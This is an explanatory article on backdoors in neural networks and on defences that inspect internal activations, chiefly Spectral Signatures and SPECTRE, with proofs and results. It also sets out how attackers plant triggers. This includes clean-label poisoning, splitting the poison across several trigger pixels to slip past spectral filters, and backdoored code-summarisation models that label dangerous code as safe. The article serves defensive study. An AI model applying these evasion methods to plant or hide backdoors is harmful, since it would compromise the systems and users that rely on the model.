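# Finding and removing neural network backdoors by inspecting internal activations

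## Backdoors in neural networks and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or transformation chosen by the attacker. On other inputs the network works as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with training data, but *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan et al., 2020) lists other possible sources, including malicious code in software libraries, dishonest hired trainers, and pretrained models from public repositories that already contain a backdoor.

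Backdoors resemble two better-known attacks. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually by a perturbation computed for that one input, to fool a network nobody has tampered with. Ordinary data poisoning corrupts the training set to make the model worse overall, which its owner will notice. A backdoor attacker wants the model to keep performing well so that people keep using it.

One family of defences reads the numbers that a network computes between input and output, and looks there for traces of the backdoor.

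### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They started with 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They copied some of the stop-sign pictures, added a small image about the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of each sign, and labelled the copies "speed limit". They then trained a sign detector on the original and altered images together.

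Gu and colleagues tried three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The resulting models classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On signs without stickers, their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model trained without altered images. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

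The averages hide a drop in one class. In the model backdoored with the bomb sticker, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. An owner might notice the low accuracy, but would need an untampered version of the model to know that it had fallen.

In this example the sticker is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target class, and each altered training picture is a poisoned sample. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, and it can be measured against one class or the whole training set. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports a working backdoor planted with 250 altered images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Those 250 images are 5% of one class and 0.5% of the whole training set.

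Two numbers measure how well an attack works. Let $F(x)$ be the label that the model gives to input $x$, let $y$ be the true label, let $T$ be the operation that adds the trigger, and let $t$ be the target class. In the notation of Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, lightly simplified:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[F(x) = y\right]$$

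$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr_{(x,y)\,:\,y \neq t}\left[F(T(x)) = t\right]$$

The condition $y \neq t$ excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Some sources omit it, including *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Omitting it makes little difference for a strong attack but matters more after a repair, because a perfectly clean classifier with ten equally sized classes would appear to have an attack success rate of about 10%.

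A successful attacker achieves both high accuracy on clean images and a high attack success rate on images containing the trigger. A test set cannot reveal the backdoor because none of its images contain the trigger that activates it.

### Poison with wrong labels and poison with right ones

Anyone who looks at the poisoned stop signs can see that they are wrongly labeled "speed limit". Researchers call this kind of mislabeling a dirty-label or corrupted-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class. A speed-limit sign with a sticker keeps its correct label, so a human reviewer finds nothing wrong with it.

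Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out because the model can classify a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it by the sign's ordinary features, so it is less likely to learn the sticker. To overcome this, attackers also distort the image, for instance with adversarial perturbations, so that the sticker is easier to learn than the ordinary features.

The distinction also affects what a defender can detect inside the network. With dirty labels, the speed-limit class contains stop signs, whose activations would differ from those of speed-limit signs even without a sticker. A clean-label attack adds no mislabeled images, so the defender has only the trigger's own effect to go on.

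### Neurons, layers and the latent representation

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The number that comes out is its activation. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. If $a_i$ is the vector of activations in layer $i$, then

$$a_i = \phi(W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

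where training sets the weights $W_i$ and constants $b_i$, $\phi$ is the non-linear function, and $a_0$ is the input itself. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers.

In convolutional networks, which are common in image work, the neurons in a layer are grouped into channels. All neurons in one channel apply the same small filter at different places in the image, so the channel maps where one pattern occurs. The last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network has 256 channels.

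The latent representation of an input is the vector of activations that a chosen layer produces for it. Two pictures that the network treats alike have representations close together. For layer $\ell$ this report of the network's state is a function $h_\ell(x)$, and *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) uses it to define the trigger's effect at that layer as a displacement, the difference between the representations of the same input with and without the trigger:

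$$b_\ell(x) = h_\ell(T(x)) - h_\ell(x)$$

Most defences inspect the last hidden layer first. The network computes its output from that layer's activations alone, using one more weighted sum and a rescaling into probabilities. So if a sticker makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, it must have changed those activations. Early layers mostly respond to edges and patches of colour, and a small sticker is only one such detail among many.

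In two studies, activations separated poisoned images from clean ones better than raw pixels did. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) poisoned 10% of a handwritten-digit dataset, then tried to sort the poisoned images from the clean ones automatically. They put 58.6% of images in the right group using raw pixels and nearly 100% using last-hidden-layer activations. Tran and colleagues also failed with raw pixels and succeeded with activations from many of the later layers, though their best results came from slightly before the end of the network.

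The rule has exceptions. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examined an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger makes the model assign each input to the class after its true one, instead of sending every input to a single target class. When the trigger was a simple patch, poisoned samples were separate from clean ones in shallow and middle layers, but the gap shrank in deeper layers.

### Two defenders

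A defender's options depend on when they encounter the problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes the person who trains a model from the person who receives it.

Suppose a company collects traffic-sign photographs from the web and trains its own classifier. It has the full training set and controls the training, but it doesn't know which samples are poisoned, or whether any are. To look for them, it can run every image through the network and compare the activations of all images labeled "speed limit", or track how quickly the model learns each image. If it finds any poisoned samples, it can delete them and retrain, or correct their labels and continue training, which takes less computation.

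Suppose a second company downloads the finished classifier but has never seen the training data. With white-box access it can read the weights and activations, and it may own a small trusted set of samples that it knows to be unpoisoned, perhaps because its own staff took the photographs. Qi and colleagues consider a trusted set of 250 to 2,000 images enough for CIFAR-10, whose full training set has 50,000. That is too few to train a good replacement, so the company has to work with the model it downloaded. It can prune the model by removing neurons or channels or setting their output to zero, or fine-tune it by training it briefly on the trusted set. It can also leave the model unchanged and check or correct each input's activations as the model runs.

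The two positions are close to mirror images. The trainer has poisoned samples and doesn't know which they are, while the recipient knows its samples are clean and has no poisoned ones to compare them with. Methods that sort samples into groups therefore suit the trainer. A recipient has to work from indirect signs, such as neurons that stay silent on clean data, or else reconstruct something like the trigger first. (A trainer can use the recipient's methods as well, and some trainer-side methods also ask for a trusted set.)

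### Why poisoned samples stand apart

Sorting poisoned samples from clean ones works only if the two differ in some detectable way. Latent separability is the assumption that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form distinct groups in the latent representation. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption as the foundation of many existing defences. Researchers have offered two explanations for latent separability.

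According to Tran and colleagues, poisoned inputs grow more distinct from clean ones as the network amplifies the trigger's signal. In the poisoned training set, the sticker alone predicts "speed limit" more reliably than any shape or colour on the sign. Training strengthens whatever helps classification, so the sticker's signal grows from layer to layer. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) models the result as addition, $h(T(x)) = h(x) + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the shift that the trigger causes. If $\delta$ is large and similar for every picture, all the poisoned samples move together, away from the clean ones.

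The other explanation is that the model learns a separate shortcut, answering "speed limit" whenever the sticker is present. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the network labels a real speed-limit sign as one because it finds speed-limit features, but gives a poisoned sign the same label because it finds stop-sign features plus the sticker. The two signs should therefore produce different activations.

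There is decent evidence that the shortcut is easy to learn. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of the training data. In all nine, the model's error fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, tested the idea more directly by attaching a tiny two-layer side branch to an image classifier and training the two together. Under five attacks, the side branch learned more of the backdoor early on and less of the real task. After one pass through the data, most poisoned samples formed a tight cluster in the side branch but were scattered in the main network, often near their true classes.

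The explanations are compatible, since a rule that is easy to learn and a strong signal tend to go together, but they sometimes lead to different predictions. If the trigger overwhelms the other features, as a strong version of the signal account holds, a poisoned sample should keep little trace of what it originally showed. Yet Chen and colleagues found poisoned digits close to clean digits of their original class, which fits the separate-rule account better. Clean-label attacks favor the signal account. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) shows the poisoned samples from two such attacks in a single dense cluster, and the only foreign thing in those images is what the attacker added.

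Neither explanation covers every attack. An all-to-all trigger cannot work as a simple shortcut, because the model still has to recognise the original sign before it can shift the label. Hou and colleagues found that networks do not learn such backdoors faster than the main task in early training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues report that poisoned samples look isolated when the network starts from pretrained weights and heavily mixed with clean ones when it starts from scratch. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), a study of speech models, the poisoned samples from one attack form no visible cluster. These plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two or three, so they can hide a gap that another method might find. Still, separation also weakens when the poisoning rate is low, and Qi and colleagues note that attackers can suppress it on purpose.

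*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that a learning algorithm treats a trigger like any other feature of the data, such as a red border or an octagonal shape. Every defence must therefore assume something about how backdoors differ from ordinary features, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

### A cluster, a direction or a neuron

Defences that rely on activations look for a backdoor in one of three forms.

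Chen and colleagues repeated the stop-sign attack on another collection of traffic signs, then computed the latent representation of every training image labeled "speed limit" and plotted the points. The points formed two clusters, one of genuine speed-limit signs and one of stickered stop signs.

A dominant direction can exist even when no gap is visible. If the trigger pushes all poisoned samples the same way, it stretches the cloud of points in that direction, and standard linear algebra can find the direction in which the points vary most. When Tran and colleagues added backdoored cars to the "cat" class, the top singular value, which measures spread along this direction, rose from about 1,017 to 1,884, while the next one rose only from 892 to 1,031. Each sample's position along the top direction then serves as a suspicion score. A cruder score based on the length of each sample's vector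 left poisoned and clean images overlapping substantially.

A trigger-responsive neuron is one that reacts mainly to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found three groups of them in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign model whose trigger, a sticker, made it assign signs to random wrong classes. These neurons were active when the sticker was present and otherwise quiet. They also helped cause the errors. After retraining the network's final layers for Swedish signs, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20. This cut accuracy on stickered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, and on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%.

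Each neuron is one axis of the latent representation, and a direction may run along one axis or at an angle to many. A defender can remove a backdoor that lies along one or a few axes by pruning those neurons. If the backdoor is spread thinly over hundreds of neurons, there may be a clear direction but no single neuron worth removing. A defender needs poisoned samples to find a cluster, because a cluster is a pattern among samples. Responsive neurons are part of the finished model, so anyone who downloads it can look for them.

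## Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE: poisoned samples along a dominant direction

Spectral Signatures is for defenders who train the model themselves, and it needs no trusted set. Tran and colleagues, who introduced it in 2018, assume the attacker can see the training data and knows the network's architecture and training procedure, but doesn't run the training.

Spectral Signatures is named after the spectrum of a matrix, here a list of numbers that measure how widely a set of points spreads along each of its main directions. If a trigger shifts all the poisoned samples the same way, one of these numbers should grow. SPECTRE, a 2021 successor, looks for the same increase when natural variation among clean images hides it.

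### The algorithm

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, poison included. The resulting model is unsafe to use, but it has learned the trigger, so its latent representations can reveal which images contain one. The defender then takes each class in turn:

1. Run all the images with that label through the network and record the latent representation $h(x_i)$ of each at a chosen layer.
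2. Compute the average representation $\bar{h}$ and subtract it from each one.
3. Stack the centred representations as the rows of a matrix $M$ and compute its top right singular vector $v$. This is the direction, written as a vector of length 1, along which the rows vary most.
4. Give each image the score $\tau_i = \left((h(x_i) - \bar{h}) \cdot v\right)^2$, its squared distance from the class average along $v$.
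5. Remove the highest-scoring images. If the defender thinks that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, the share to remove is $1.5\varepsilon$.

After cleaning every class, the defender trains a new network on the remaining images, starting from random weights.

Step 4 uses a square because the poisoned samples can lie at either end of $v$. The extra half in step 5 allows for clean images that score higher than poisoned ones. The algorithm does not test whether a class contains poison, and it removes the same share from every class. It also needs a value for $\varepsilon$, which a real defender has to guess.

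### When the top direction finds the poison

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the scores work. Let the clean samples of a class follow a distribution $D$ with mean $\mu_D$, and the poisoned ones a distribution $W$ with mean $\mu_W$. Let the poison make up a fraction $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of the class, and suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The condition is

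$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

When it holds, some cut-off distance along $v$ separates the groups almost completely, with less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples beyond it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples short of it.

The proof starts from the covariance matrix of the mixed class, which records the variance in every direction. Write $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$ for the gap between the means, and $S$ for the average of the two groups' own covariance matrices, weighted by group size. Then

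$$\Sigma_{\text{class}} = S + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The first term is the spread within each group. The second term exists only because the groups have different centres, and it adds variance along $\Delta$, the line joining those centres.

Along that line the mixture has a variance of at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$. Since $v$ is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along $v$ must be at least as large. The formula also caps the variance along $v$, because the spread inside the groups contributes at most $\sigma^2$. Together these give

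$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2 \;\leq\; \sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(v\cdot\Delta)^2.$$

By the condition, $\sigma^2$ is at most $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|^2/6$. Substituting this and rearranging,

$$(v\cdot\Delta)^2 \;\geq\; \left(1 - \frac{1}{6(1-\varepsilon)}\right)\|\Delta\|^2 \;\geq\; \frac{2}{3}\|\Delta\|^2 \;\geq\; \frac{4\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

So $v$ points within about 35 degrees of the line between the two means, and along $v$ the means are at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart.

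The last step is Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution: at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of samples lie $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or more from their own mean. A cut halfway between the two means therefore puts at most about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group on the wrong side. (The score measures distance from the average of the whole class, which lies slightly off the clean average, so the full argument needs a little more bookkeeping. Tran and colleagues say that they didn't try to optimise the constants.)

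With $\sigma = 1$, the means must lie $\sqrt{60} \approx 7.7$ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and $\sqrt{600} \approx 24.5$ apart if 1% is. A small poisoned fraction adds little variance, so the poisoned samples have to lie further out before the top direction aligns with them.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality covers even the worst possible distribution, and real groups usually overlap less than it allows. If both groups were normally distributed along $v$ with a standard deviation of 1 and means 7.7 apart, fewer than one sample in ten thousand would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint.

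The cat class, to which Tran and colleagues added backdoored cars, also shows that the method can work when the condition is not met. Assuming 500 poisoned cars, a rough calculation from the published statistics puts the two means about 81 units apart. The clean cats have a standard deviation of about 14 along their widest direction, so the condition requires a gap of about 117. Yet the method left at most four of the 500 poisoned images behind in every attack on the cat class that Tran and colleagues list at this poisoning rate.

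### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues chose eight pairs of source and target classes, four by hand and four at random. For each pair, they generated a trigger, either a single pixel, an X or an L, with a random colour and position. They added 250 or 500 source-class images containing the trigger to the 5,000 images of the target class. They then trained a ResNet (a common type of convolutional network), cleaned the data and retrained.

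The representations came from the late layers that had worked best. A real defender couldn't choose layers this way, because doing so requires knowing which images are poisoned.

Adding backdoored planes to the bird class raised the top singular value from about 1,194 to 1,613. The second value after poisoning (1,207) is close to the original first, and the new third (1,130) is close to the original second (1,116). The poison seems to have added one new direction at the top and pushed the natural ones down a place. The cat class shows the same pattern, with a larger jump in the top value.

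The table below gives selected results. The last column is the share of triggered images that a network trained only on clean data misclassifies as the target class, which is the lowest figure a defence could reasonably aim for.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Left after removal | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 57 | 74.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
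| Bird | 500 | 7 | 89.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 24 | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 10 | 88.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 0 | 99.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cat, another attack | 250 | 0 | 98.6% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

The weakest result is in the first row, where 57 of 250 poisoned images survived. Retraining still brought the attack success rate down to 2.0%, so a defender only has to find enough poisoned images that the network can't learn the trigger from the rest.

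That row also has the weakest attack. Where the attack success rate was 97% or more, at most four poisoned images remained. The method worked best on the most dangerous backdoors, which fits the idea that a network that has learned a trigger well also represents it strongly. The later tests of SPECTRE show that this pattern doesn't always hold.

### What the cleaning costs

Suppose the attacker has poisoned 500 images, all in one class, and the defender guesses the number correctly. Step 5 removes $1.5 \times 500 = 750$ images from each class. The defender doesn't know the target class, so they clean all ten and remove 7,500 images. At most 500 of those are poisoned, so at least 7,000 are clean, which is 14% of the original 50,000.

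Removing some clean images along with the poisoned ones seems to do little harm on CIFAR-10. In the main experiments, the retrained networks had a clean accuracy of 92.2% to 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained only on clean data. But the method removes the images that are most unusual along the top direction, and in other datasets those might be a rare subgroup that the model needs to train on.

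When Tran and colleagues submitted the paper to NeurIPS, the main objection was that the method can't distinguish an unusual but harmless group from a poisoned one. One reviewer pointed out that a legitimate class can contain several distinct groups, such as a "mammals" class with bears, dogs and cats. Harmless outliers could fill the removal list and leave the poison in the data.

In the paper's one test of this kind, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", then planted backdoors using cars labelled as pets and pets labelled as cars. Filtering left at most six poisoned images in any run, and the attack success rate after retraining never exceeded 0.3%.

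After reading the reply to the reviews, the reviewer was still unconvinced and wanted a test with harmless outliers or sharply separate groups. This request seems fair. Cats and dogs are an easy case because they are about equally common in the merged class and look fairly similar. A small clean group far from everything else would be harder, because the algorithm could not distinguish it from poison. Two reviewers also noted that nobody had tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

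Spectral scores can also fail when too much of the training data is poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) reports that at 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the scores did barely better than chance. A randomly chosen poisoned image outscored a randomly chosen clean one 54.5% of the time. The paper doesn't explain why.

The algorithm suggests an explanation. If the 10% is a share of the whole training set and all the poisoned images went into one class, that class held about 5,000 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones. The class average then lies midway between the two groups, so a score based on distance from the average can't separate them, however far apart they are. This is why the proof requires $\varepsilon < 1/2$.

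### Why the top direction can miss weak poison

Small amounts of poison are a more practical concern, since an attacker would rather alter as few images as possible. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, measured how few are enough. They put a single coloured pixel on pictures of trucks and labelled them "deer". With 125 poisoned images the attack success rate was 63%. They then applied Spectral Signatures, which removed no poisoned images at all, only clean deer. After retraining, the attack success rate was 83%. (They trained one network per condition, so some of that rise may be chance.)

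In this experiment, the attack worked with roughly 64 or more poisoned images, but Spectral Signatures needed more than 256 to detect the backdoor. An attacker who used a number between those two could install a working backdoor that the defence couldn't find.

This happens because clean data varies more along some directions than others. Suppose the clean images of a class have a standard deviation of 10 along direction A, which might reflect how much sky is in the picture, and 1 along direction B. The trigger moves 2% of the class by 8 units along B, which puts those images eight standard deviations from the clean average. The variance along A is 100, while the mixture formula gives about $1 + 0.02 \times 0.98 \times 64 \approx 2.25$ along B. The top direction is therefore A, along which poisoned and clean images look the same.

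An attacker can also hide the poison on purpose. Hayase and colleagues split the poisoned images into two or three groups and gave each group a different trigger pixel. At test time they applied all the pixels at once, which strengthens the trigger. Because the groups move in different directions, none adds much variance to any one direction. With 500 poisoned images in two groups, Spectral Signatures found only 172, and the attack success rate after retraining was still 91%.

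### Whitening with robust estimates

SPECTRE whitens the representations, which means rescaling them so that clean data has the same spread in every direction. In the example above, this divides distances along A by 10 and leaves distances along B unchanged. The variance along A falls to 1 while the variance along B stays at 2.25, so B becomes the top direction.

To whiten the data this way, the defender needs the mean and covariance of the clean samples, but has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. SPECTRE estimates them using robust estimation, a set of statistical methods for recovering the properties of a distribution from a partly corrupted sample.

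The estimator assumes that clean representations follow a Gaussian distribution. It computes a covariance from all the samples, then searches for the pattern of spread that differs most from that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. If the difference is large, it drops the samples with the most extreme values on that pattern and repeats the process on the rest. Once the difference is small, it returns the current covariance. A similar loop estimates the mean. SPECTRE still scores every sample afterwards, including those dropped from the estimates.

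For Gaussian data, theory guarantees an error in the covariance of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but the number of samples required grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The representations here had 4,096 dimensions, so at $\varepsilon = 10\%$ the formula gives more than a billion samples, ignoring constants, whereas a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000.

SPECTRE therefore first projects the data onto its top $k$ singular directions, where $k$ is usually below 100. Writing $U$ for the matrix of those directions, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ for the robust estimates, the whitened representation of sample $i$ is

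$$\tilde{h}_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\left(U^\top h(x_i) - \hat\mu\right).$$

Even with $k = 50$ the formula asks for 250,000 samples, so the guarantee explains the design better than it explains the experimental results.

### Why ordinary whitening fails

Whitening with the ordinary covariance of all the samples would be simpler, but in the two-direction example it would leave no direction standing out. The ordinary variance along B is 2.25, which includes the poison's contribution, so dividing by it brings the variance along B down to 1, the same as along A.

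Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) make this argument in general form in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. They construct a case in which clean data spreads widely in every direction except one, and all the poison sits a short distance out along that one. Without whitening, the direction of greatest variance is almost at right angles to the poison. The poisoned samples land near the centre of the clean ones and get low scores, so the filter removes clean samples and the poisoned share can only rise. With ordinary whitening, every direction has the same variance, so the top direction is effectively random and, in a space with many dimensions, very unlikely to point towards the poison.

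This argument applies only to scores that use just the top direction. A score based on a sample's total distance from the centre might still detect some sign of poisoning after ordinary whitening, although in many dimensions the natural variation in that distance would tend to obscure it.

Wang and colleagues also prove that robust whitening works, under stronger assumptions. They take both groups to be Gaussian, require the poisoned samples to be less spread out than the clean ones, and require a large sample. Let $\rho$ be the distance between the two means after whitening with the true clean covariance, and let $\xi < 1$ bound the variance of the poison on that scale. If

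$$\rho \geq c_m\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon) + \xi},$$

then filtering cuts the poisoned share from $\varepsilon$ to at most a constant times $\varepsilon^m$. The defender can have any power $m$, but a higher one needs a wider gap.

When the poisoned share drops from 10% to 1%, the required gap grows at most about 1.4-fold here, compared with 3.2-fold in the condition for Spectral Signatures. The unit of distance is also more favourable, because $\rho$ counts standard deviations of the clean data along the poison's own direction, while $\sigma$ in the earlier condition covers the widest direction. The size of $c_m$ isn't known, so the theorem can't establish whether a particular attack is detectable.

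### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, SPECTRE still has to turn each vector into a single suspicion score. One option is to use the squared distance along the top direction, as Spectral Signatures does. Another is the squared length of the whole vector. Hayase and colleagues found that either can fail, and chose a formula that moves between them:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde{h}_i^\top Q_\alpha \tilde{h}_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q_\alpha)}, \qquad Q_\alpha = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right).$$

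Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened samples, $\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2$ is the largest variance of those samples in any direction, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which the covariance would equal if the data were clean and the whitening perfect. The name "quantum entropy" comes from the optimisation problem that $Q_\alpha$ solves, and the method does not involve quantum physics.

The formula gives a weight of $e^0 = 1$ to a direction with a variance of 1, as expected of clean data. The direction with the largest variance gets $e^\alpha$, which is about 55 at $\alpha = 4$, the value Hayase and colleagues use throughout. At $\alpha = 0$, all directions count equally, and the score is the squared length divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, only the top direction counts.

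Scoring by the top direction alone and counting all directions equally fail on different attacks. With 500 images poisoned by one pixel, the trigger left a strong trace across many directions, and the top direction pointed 36 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned averages. Scoring by the top direction alone missed 118 poisoned images, while $\alpha = 4$ missed none. With 62 images poisoned in three groups, the trace was confined to a single direction, and counting all directions equally diluted it. As a result, equal counting missed 22 poisoned images, compared with 5 at $\alpha = 4$.

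SPECTRE also uses this score to choose $k$, because no fixed value works for every attack. One clean-label attack required $k$ to be 55 or less, while a very small two-pixel attack required at least 85. For each value of $k$, SPECTRE removes the suspects, whitens the data again using only the remaining samples, and computes the average score of the full class. If the removed samples include the poison, they now lie far from the rest and raise the average, so SPECTRE keeps the $k$ with the highest average. Across the attacks, this removed 98.2% of the poison on average, compared with 98.6% for the best $k$ chosen with hindsight. With $k$ fixed at 20, the average was 76.5%, and in at least one attack SPECTRE removed no poison.

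Comparing the highest average score across classes also identifies the target class. This comparison picked the right class in every attack with a success rate above 33%. The defender can then clean one class instead of ten, removing 750 images rather than 7,500 in the earlier example.

### How SPECTRE performed

Hayase and colleagues tested both methods against the truck-to-deer attacks on CIFAR-10 and gave each one the true number of poisoned images. Besides pixel triggers, they tried a periodic trigger, a faint wave pattern across the whole image. The table gives attack success rates after retraining, with the number of poisoned images removed in brackets.

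| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% (471) | 0.0% (500) |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% (103) | 0.1% (249) |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% (0) | 0.0% (122) |
| Three pixels in turn | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% (147) | 0.0% (486) |
| One wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% (19) | 0.4% (493) |
| One wave pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% (0) | 0.0% (123) |

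Clean accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 93.5% throughout. On clean-label attacks, SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in every case where the attack succeeded more than 10% of the time. Of 125 poisoned images made by one of the clean-label methods, Spectral Signatures found one and SPECTRE found all 125.

Spectral Signatures did much worse here than in the original experiments by Tran and colleagues. In those experiments, 250 poisoned images were usually enough for the method to remove nearly all of them, but here it missed 147 of 250. The trigger may explain part of the gap, because Tran and colleagues also used X and L shapes, which are larger than a pixel. But Spectral Signatures also found only 19 of the 500 images poisoned with the wave pattern, even though that attack was very successful, so a strong attack doesn't guarantee a strong trace along the top direction.

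The wave pattern reached an attack success rate of 74% with only 62 poisoned images. The 57 poisoned images left over in the original bird experiment did no harm, but a similar number with a different trigger could be enough for a working backdoor.

SPECTRE also fails on some pairs of classes. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks on nine other pairs, with four attacks on each. The attack success rate was above 10% in 6 of the 36 runs after SPECTRE, all with three-pixel attacks, and in 32 after Spectral Signatures. In SPECTRE's worst case, with 125 poisoned images of dogs labelled as cats, it found only one of them, and the attack success rate after retraining was 67%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges clean and poisoned representations at an earlier layer than the one they inspected. Other methods, covered later, inspect several layers for this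 reason.

SPECTRE fails differently when training is continuous. Wang and colleagues tested it in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Each participant sent the average representation of its samples from the target class, and the server used SPECTRE to exclude suspicious participants in every round. When 15% of participants were malicious, the attack success rate after long training was 76% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on a set of handwritten digits.

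Some poison got past the filter in each round, and over many rounds the model learned the trigger anyway. Wang and colleagues trained a second model using SPECTRE's filter, stopped its training early, and used its prediction whenever the main model predicted the target class. This cut the attack success rates to 1.4% and 0.7%. A defender who cleans a fixed dataset once and retrains once has an easier task.

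### How much the settings matter

Most later users of Spectral Signatures kept a standard configuration. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that configuration suits models that work with computer code. The models read a Python function and wrote a one-sentence summary. The backdoor made them describe any function containing the trigger as loading safely from disk, which could hide dangerous code from a reviewer.

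They used three types of trigger: a fixed piece of code that does nothing, useless code generated at random from a grammar, and variable names adapted to each function. They tested each type at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, for a total of nine attacks. They ran 28 versions of the defence against each attack, varying the number of top directions used for scoring, the share of data removed, and the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5, two pretrained code models). Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

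Earlier studies of code models had used ten directions and removed a share of samples equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues counted another setting as better in six of the nine attacks, although in one of the six the attack success rates were equal. The largest difference was for the grammar-based trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, where the standard setting left the attack success rate at 100% and the best one cut it to 4.3%. For the fixed trigger at 5%, the figures were 98% and 28%. Tuning did little against the grammar-based trigger at 10%, where even the best of the 28 versions left the attack success rate at 99%.

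The number of directions mattered most when poison was scarce. At a 1% poisoning rate, versions with ten or more directions left an average attack success rate of 11%, compared with 98% for versions with three or fewer. This is expected from the analysis behind SPECTRE, since weak poison tends to lie outside the top few directions. Le and colleagues also recommend using few directions at 5% and 10%, but the evidence for that is weak because the averages at those rates differ by about 6 and 2 percentage points, well within the reported uncertainty.

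So the best setting depends on the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know. Le and colleagues suggest a way to estimate it roughly. If the test data comes from the same poisoned source as the training data, a heavily poisoned model will score suspiciously well on it, because it has learned to produce the attacker's sentence. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely generated text matches a reference, a clean model scored 17.7. Models trained and tested on data with 10% poison scored about 26, while those with 1% poison scored between 17.4 and 19.5. A score far above published results would therefore suggest heavy poisoning, but a normal score wouldn't rule out light poisoning.

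To judge these defences, many researchers report recall, the share of poisoned samples that a method removes. Across all the settings in the study, however, recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the defence's success after retraining, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. Researchers who plant their own poison can use the second measure to compare settings without retraining a model for each one. A defender facing a real attack can't calculate either measure, because both require knowing which samples are poisoned.

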